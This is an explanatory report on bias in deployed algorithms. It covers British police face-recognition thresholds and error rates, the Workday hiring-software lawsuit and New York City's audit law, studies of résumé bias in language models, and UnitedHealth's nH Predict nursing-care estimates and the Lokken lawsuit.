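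Error rates depend heavily on a setting called the matching threshold. When police upload a photograph of an unknown person, the software compares it with every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then lists the people whose scores exceed the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also makes the software miss more of the people the police are looking for.

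For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people of each sex. The database also held a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false. The table gives the results as percentages of searches.

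| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

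Suppose police search for 1,000 people who are in the database and 1,000 who are not. If they lowered the match threshold from 0.85 to 0.75, they would find 21 more of the people in the database, but 129 more searches would produce a false match. The false matches would be unevenly distributed. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches about a hundred times as often as searches for White women.

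Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false matches, but success rates then differed by ethnicity. The software found the right person in 98 per cent of searches for Asian volunteers, 91 per cent for White volunteers and 87 per cent for Black volunteers. The two kinds of error harm different people. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can make a suspect of someone in the database who resembles the person in the uploaded photograph, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity.

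### Acting on a bad match

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts how staff acting on bad matches confronted customers, banned some and searched an 11-year-old girl. These customers were disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years, citing inadequate safeguards before deployment and higher false-positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

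Rite Aid stood to gain from any theft the system prevented, while its mistakes harmed innocent customers. The ban removed that incentive at one company for five years. The commission has since stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases, so a similar action today would probably have to be based on the missing safeguards rather than the racial gap.

The consequences can be worse when police act on a bad match. Officers arrested Robert Williams, a Black father from suburban Detroit, on suspicion of stealing watches after state police software wrongly matched him to footage from the shop. They handcuffed him in front of his family and neighbours and held him for hours, according to Scientific American's *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart*. Williams sued, and the Detroit police settled in 2024.

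The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by March 2026, and blames people as much as the software. Most of the people arrested were not white, but police also jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months. Nine is a minimum because a case is counted only if someone discovers that the software was used. People also cannot sue over a search they never hear about.

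### More leads or fewer errors

British police use the Cognitec algorithm to search about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They upload pictures from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, provides the system, and police forces use it. A minister kept to this division of roles in an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), when she said the Home Office had commissioned the tests so that forces could satisfy themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality.

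Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. It reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained of losing investigative leads. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56 to 14 per cent.

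In other words, three-quarters of the searches that used to produce a lead no longer did. How much this hurt investigations depends on how many of the missing leads pointed to the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches and lost only 1.6 per cent of the right ones. But the test used sharp photographs. A blurred picture from a security camera may get a low score even against the right person, so a strict threshold probably loses more good leads in real investigations. The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. Police could have followed up a sample of the lost leads to estimate how many were right, but Wilding and Boffey mention no such check.

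Nobody made money from the lower threshold, but police forces benefit from leads that solve cases and do not suffer the harm when an innocent person becomes a suspect. They had a serious reason to want more leads, since a missed match may leave a rapist free. But they made the choice for everyone else, largely out of public view. According to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias some 14 months after police chiefs did, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place".

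The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. The Home Office says that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. At thresholds that low, at least one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false match.

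By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

### What changed in 2026

When the Home Office published the test results in December 2025, it said human checks protected the public. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must review every possible match and treat it as intelligence to follow up, not as evidence. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how this worked.

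The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know the results were not evidence, and that some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Human review looks like a weak safeguard here, as it did with the health-risk score, where doctors corrected hardly any of the bias.

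The technical fix is late. The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and had the National Physical Laboratory test it. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", and the ministry expected it to be in use in 2026. In November 2026, however, the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start introducing it the following year. By then police chiefs had known about the bias for more than two years.

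Essex Police, by contrast, stopped using its live system, which scans passers-by through cameras, after a study found possible racial bias. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the force worked with the supplier and sought further academic advice during the pause. The force later said it was ready to resume. Pausing a local camera system is easier than switching off a national database search, but the example shows that a force can choose to address errors before it continues using a system.

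The Information Commissioner's Office audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Muncaster (2026) reported in August that the office was pressing forces to follow its recommendations (*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

After a public consultation that closed in February, the government announced in November that it would create an independent watchdog and require independent bias tests for police technology. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes these as high-level proposals. If they become law, a police body would find it harder to keep a biased setting secret. That depends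 on the tests covering the threshold officers actually use, because an algorithm can pass at a threshold of 0.90 and fail badly at 0.75.

### Accuracy and the case against surveillance

Some critics think that focusing on error rates misses the main problem. Privacy International (2026) argues that governments should first ask whether to use such technologies at all and whether something less intrusive would work, and should prohibit the most harmful ones. On this view, audits may even make things worse by making a dubious product seem respectable.

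More accurate face recognition can increase surveillance. Suppose police run 10,000 searches a month for people who are not in their database, and 3 per cent of the searches produce a false match. That is 300 false matches. A better algorithm cuts the rate to 0.3 per cent, or 30 false matches. If police trust it enough to run ten times as many searches, they will get 300 false matches again and will be searching for far more people.

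If police search disproportionately for one group, that group will suffer more false matches even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. The National Physical Laboratory found that the mix of people in the uploaded photographs can affect who gets wrongly listed more than bias in the algorithm does. Ethnic minority people made up 24 per cent of those whom South Wales Police selected for officer-initiated face checks in 2025, but about 7 per cent of the population, according to figures that Bot Mutiny cites.

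Face recognition can cause harm even when it is accurate. William Webster oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he warns that the technology conflicts with rights such as privacy and peaceful assembly. Cameras that correctly identified everyone at a protest would discourage protest more than cameras that often made mistakes.

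Supporters reply that the benefits are large. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap, and notes that overall crime there fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. The arrests are real benefits, but a before-and-after comparison in one district cannot show that the cameras caused the fall in crime.

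Accuracy is not enough, but that objection does not make audits pointless. British police forces kept using a system they knew was biased, so leaving software inaccurate does not reliably limit surveillance. It mostly turns more innocent people into suspects. Limits on use have to come from rules about when police may search and for whom. The government has promised a law that would let police use face recognition only when it is proportionate and intelligence-led. Webster supports the plan but points out that it does not yet explain how to measure proportionality or who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable.

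## Hiring software: the Workday lawsuit and New York City's audit law

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis products on photographs they chose. Hiring software is harder for outsiders to test because it runs inside employers' recruitment systems and applicants usually see only the rejection. Much of what the public knows about it comes from lawsuits, where a judge can order a company to hand over records.

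### How the software ranks applicants

Workday, an American company that sells personnel software, offers employers a tool called Candidate Skills Match. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit against the company, the tool extracts the skills in a job posting and in an application or résumé, then estimates how well they match. The employer sees a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Software like this can influence who gets a job without rejecting anyone, because a recruiter with 400 applications and one afternoon will open the strong ones first and may never reach the rest.

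Other tools learn from past hiring. The developer takes records of earlier applicants, labels each one "hired" or "not hired", and trains a model to predict that label for new applicants. But the label only shows whom recruiters chose, and they may not have chosen the people who would have done the job best. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all equally capable, once applied to a company, and its recruiters hired 200 of the men and 100 of the women. A model that predicts those decisions accurately will rate a typical man twice as likely to be hired as a typical woman. Deleting sex from the records does little good if the model can infer it from hobbies, colleges or career breaks. Job performance would be a better label, but an employer can observe it only for the people it hired, and the performance record is often just a manager's opinion.

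In October 2018, Reuters described an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon. Engineers had trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers made it neutral to those terms but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

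### Employers buy speed

Hiring software helps employers handle large numbers of applications. The plaintiffs in the Workday case, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting system in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million job offers (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about 13 applications for every offer. Workday promised on its website to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

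An employer notices right away how many hours hiring software saves but never sees the good applicants it missed, so the employer has little reason to complain to the vendor. Applicants usually don't know that software was involved. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, cites surveys in which more than 80 per cent of American employers use AI in hiring. It notes that few people have sued, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing about the software and partly to the complexity of such cases.

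Even people who wanted to join the case against Workday had trouble finding out whether the company's tools had affected them. Workday objected to disclosing its customer list. In a tentative ruling, the Northern District of California (2025) acknowledged that disclosure might harm the company and proposed that applicants type in employers' names themselves.

### What Derek Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, and all of them had rejected him.

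Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another posting, at Hewlett Packard, listed qualifications that allegedly mirrored those for the contract job he was already doing there. He argues that Workday trained its tools on biased data and that they disadvantage applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. His résumé gives his college and his graduation year, 1995, which a reader or a model could use to infer his race and age. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression are likely to do worse on them.

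Mobley's hundred rejections are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show on their own why he was rejected. By the 2024 figures, an average application had about a 7.6 per cent chance of leading to an offer. If every attempt had that chance independently, roughly one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row, or several hundred among a million people who each applied 100 times. Real applications are not independent, since someone whose résumé suits the jobs badly will keep failing for the same reason.

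### Can a software vendor discriminate?

American employment law mostly regulates employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show why the law applied to Workday. He filed a new complaint, and in July 2024 she let most of the case proceed.

Lin relied on the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of one. If an employer hands a traditional function such as rejecting applicants to another company, that company can be liable as its agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this by using its software to recommend some applicants and reject others.

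During the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody appeared to be liable in that case without agent liability.

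Lin also specified that a vendor is not an agent if its product merely carries out criteria that the employer chose. For example, if an employer used a spreadsheet program to sort applicants by age and ignored the older ones, the company that made the program would not be responsible.

This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because it puts liability on the company that can change the model. Workday objects that it doesn't control how customers use its tools, and a spokesperson told HR Dive that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes." A vendor could have to pay for decisions it never saw, made by employers who ignored its grades or gave them far too much weight. But if the grades themselves are worse for older people, only the vendor can fix them for every customer at once.

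Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency. The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, so Mobley has to prove that the tools caused a significant disparity, but not that anyone intended it.

### The case grows

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group lawsuit that covers only people who choose to join. Anyone aged 40 or over could qualify if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but not recommended them. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday had rejected the applicant automatically.

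Workday warned that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in that period. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Plaintiffs at this stage have to show only that they plausibly share a common complaint, and the main consequence is that the court sends out notices. Lin did not find that discrimination had occurred.

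Lin later extended the case to applicants ranked or screened by HiredScore, a separate product that Workday had acquired, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive names HiredScore's two AI features as Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to reconsider. People had until 7 March 2026 to join the case, according to Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 15,000 people joined.

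Workday also argued that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let the company appeal the ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age claim could still fail, because two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have sided with employers on this question.

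The June 2026 ruling also widened the case. Workday argued that California's anti-discrimination law should not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs outside the state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains why Lin disagreed. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, so any wrongdoing would have happened in California wherever the applicant lived. Lin also held that Workday's liability under this law does not depend on its customers' liability.

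In the same ruling, Lin let stand a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen out people with health conditions. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. She also struck a theory that Workday was liable for using such tools in its own hiring.

### Workday's attempt to break up the group

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Unlike a collective, a class action generally includes everyone affected without requiring them to sign up. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, the 15,000 would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).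 Few probably would, because the statistical evidence can cost more than one applicant could recover.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the lawsuit.

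Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument based on the rejections. It is much weaker evidence that the tools are fair, because individual applicants couldn't notice even a large bias. If a tool cut an older person's chance of an offer from 7.6 to 5 per cent, that person would fail to get an offer 95 times in 100 instead of about 92.

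Comparing the grades of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would settle the matter, but apparently nobody in the case has done this. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data that the company and others had to produce contain no ages. It also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation years or work histories could often stand in for age.

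The missing age data are a problem for both sides. The plaintiffs have to prove a disparity, and Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups. Those tests probably can't cover age unless the company gets ages from another source or estimates them.

Workday's other main reply is that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That would answer a claim of intentional discrimination, but a tool can disadvantage a group without using the protected trait, as the hospital risk score did with Black patients. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

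### Suing over secrecy instead of bias

Applicants who can't get the data to prove a disparity might prefer a law that entitles them to see their own file. Erin Kistler and another job seeker invoked such a law in January 2026, when they sued Eightfold, a rival of Workday, in a California court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score from zero to five for each person's fit for a job. They argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that lets people see and correct their credit files.

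If they are right, employers would have to tell applicants about the report and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors. Kistler would not have to show that Eightfold's software treats any group worse. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses information that candidates share or its customers provide.

The consumer-reporting approach avoids Mobley's hardest problem but offers a narrower remedy. Applicants can use it to correct false entries in their files, but it can't do much about a score that uses accurate facts, such as a graduation year, in a way that disadvantages older people. Still, rejected applicants would learn that the software exists, which they need to know before they can bring a discrimination claim.

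### New York's audit law

New York City tried to make employers publish evidence of bias without waiting for a lawsuit. Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these employers and agencies must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish the results, and notify candidates that it is in use. Enforcement began in July 2023.

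The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women for interview. The selection rates are 40 and 24 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is

0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6.

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool would have had to select 32 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The ratio might help someone sue under another law.

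For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But if an employer interviews only the top 5 per cent, two groups may be equally likely to score above the median and still have very different chances of an interview, a difference this comparison would miss. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability, so they would not have tested most of what Mobley alleges.

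Another weakness is that the city's rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. Combining them can reverse the audit's result, as in this invented example.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 60 of 100 (60%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Employer Y | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Combined | 120 of 400 (30%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 1.17 |

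Women do worse at both employers but appear to do better overall, because most of them applied to the employer that interviews a larger share of its applicants. Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. This will matter if Mobley reaches trial. Lin accepted in 2025 that statistics across many employers can prove a disparity even if some employers show none, but Workday wants the court to look at each job separately. A sound analysis would compare applicants for the same job and then combine the results.

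### Why so few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that New York City's audit law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used such tools. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law does not cover them. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer that treats the software's score as one factor among several, with no more weight than the others, can conclude that it has nothing to publish. Workday's argument that humans make the decisions could therefore help its customers in New York too.

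Human judgement may not add much protection against biased hiring software. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races about equally often. When the advice favoured one race, they favoured that race too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

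The city has done little to check employers' decisions about whether the law covers them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

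According to a summary of the review reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. With little to fear from enforcement, many employers probably risked less by publishing nothing than by publishing a poor ratio, which could bring bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit.

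The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. More inspections would help, but requiring every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool would help more. Inspectors could then check that statement instead of guessing why an employer has posted nothing online.

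### Experiments with identical résumés

Many newer hiring products run on language models, which researchers can test without a vendor's permission. They take a résumé, change only the name to suggest a different race or sex, and see whether the model's assessment changes. These tests have produced conflicting results, even about which groups the models favour.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three language models that turn texts into lists of numbers and compare the lists to measure how similar the texts are. The study compared more than 500 résumés with more than 500 job descriptions, using 120 first names. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. They favoured men's names in about 52 per cent and women's in 11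 per cent.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five chatbot models to score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

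Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps in the other direction on race as well. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they gave models realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Models that had seemed fair in simpler tests now favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help. The researchers had more success neutralising the directions in a model's internal calculations that corresponded to race and sex, which usually brought the gap below 1 per cent.

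These findings can all be correct, because measuring how close two texts are is a different task from asking a chatbot for a judgement. Developers also train chatbots to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, and this training may overcorrect in some settings. The percentages are not comparable either, because Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1 per cent is how often a preference appeared, however small, while the other two studies measured its size.

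All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A name is also only one clue to an applicant's demographic group, and none of the studies tested whether a graduation year from the 1990s lowers a score, which is the central question for Workday's 15,000 plaintiffs. An employer can learn little about its own software from a general claim that AI favours or disfavours some group. It needs to test the actual product with its own job postings and instructions, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

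### Washington retreats, some states step in

The federal government at first supported Mobley. The EEOC opposed Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed, citing its own guidance on AI and disparate impact, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules wherever they could. AARP, which represents older Americans, has since defended disparate-impact theory in the Workday case, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports.

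Hiring software lends some support to the Justice Department's constitutional argument that fear of liability will tempt employers to hire by race. A vendor whose product has an impact ratio of 0.6 could raise it to 0.8 within minutes by adding points to one group's scores, although federal law has banned that adjustment for employment tests since 1991. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps in favour of Black and female candidates, which shows that discrimination can disadvantage white and male candidates too.

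But vendors have other ways to reduce a disparity. They can choose a better label, as researchers did for the hospital score without using race, or drop a requirement that has little to do with the job. The constitutional argument is also mostly about race. It is weaker against the claim that the 15,000 people joined in the Workday case, because that claim concerns age and rests on a separate statute.

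Some employers argue, more practically, that human recruiters may be more biased than software. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to big companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names. Software leaves records that make its biases easier to prove, so strict liability could push employers back to recruiters whose biases are harder to detect. That risk is a reason to hold software and recruiters to the same standard. Removing the standard would remove an employer's incentive to find out which is fairer.

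With the federal agencies withdrawing, enforcement depends on private lawsuits and the states. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use postcodes as a proxy for such groups, and must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. New York City's law requires disclosure but does not forbid discriminatory results.

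Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any American state so far. A rejected applicant must still find out that the employer used AI and show that it discriminated.

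## An insurer's algorithm for ending nursing care: nH Predict

Older Americans whose insurer stops paying for their nursing care get a written notice and can appeal through four levels, whereas rejected job applicants usually get no explanation and have nobody to appeal to. Because few of these patients appeal, it is hard to tell how often the insurer was wrong, and its mistakes cost it little.

The main dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and doctors for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the member's care. The insurer therefore keeps more of that amount if it covers fewer days in a nursing home.

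UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) points out that Congress wanted private plans to control costs. One argument for this is that a nursing home that charges by the day earns more when patients stay longer than they need to.

### How an estimate becomes a limit

The company naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for insurers. It began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with similar patients in a database of 6 million. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the software uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It then estimates the patient's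 medical needs, length of stay and discharge date.

Such an estimate can help a family arrange home care in time. But how long past patients stayed is only a proxy for how long they needed to stay. Some patients presumably left because their insurer stopped paying, and their short stays would lower the estimates for later patients, much as low spending on Black patients lowered their health-risk scores.

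Even an accurate estimate harms patients if the insurer treats it as a limit. Suppose the software correctly predicts that five similar patients will need an average of 17 days of nursing care, and they need 8, 11, 14, 20 and 32 days. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, the last two patients lose a total of 18 days of care, and the insurer pays for 67 days instead of 85.

In 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated how naviHealth used its predictions. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database describes the internal documents they obtained. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 per cent. Managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former manager said naviHealth fired her for missing the target and falling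 behind on paperwork.

One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to a manager's average, a patient could still stay much longer than predicted, but others would have to leave early to compensate.

### Who makes the decision

UnitedHealth says nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. In its court filing, the company says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a patient still needs a nursing home, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case. It says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that a naviHealth spokesperson called the predicted lengths of stay "estimates only", and that naviHealth boasted on its website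 about saving plans money by restricting care.

The estimate could influence the outcome even if a physician signs every denial. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay. A coordinator whose job depends on matching the estimate has a reason to schedule that review near the predicted discharge date and to send the case to a physician.

There is also some evidence that physicians looked at the estimates, though it is a single case and does not establish a general practice. Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, who was insured by Security Health Plan, another naviHealth customer. The algorithm predicted that she would stay 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer denied payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that number in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria.

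Case managers were given a stricter target in 2023. If stays moved closer to the predictions that year, with similar patients and the same software, the change of target was probably responsible, because a stricter target would not make patients' recoveries more predictable.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action accusing UnitedHealth of using nH Predict in place of physicians.

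Judge John Tunheim let part of the case proceed in February 2025. Patients normally have to finish Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth made finishing virtually impossible. They said the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got close to a final decision. Tunheim had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

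The other obstacle was that federal Medicare law overrides state law on matters it already regulates, including how insurers decide what to cover. Tunheim therefore dismissed five of the seven claims, including bad faith and unfair insurance practices. He allowed the other two to proceed, which were breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions, and a court can determine whether the company kept that promise without ruling on who needed more care.

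This reasoning allowed the lawsuit to proceed but narrowed it. If the plaintiffs win, they will have shown that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who makes decisions, not that the decisions were medically wrong. Another insurer might avoid such a claim by disclosing its use of software in its plan documents.

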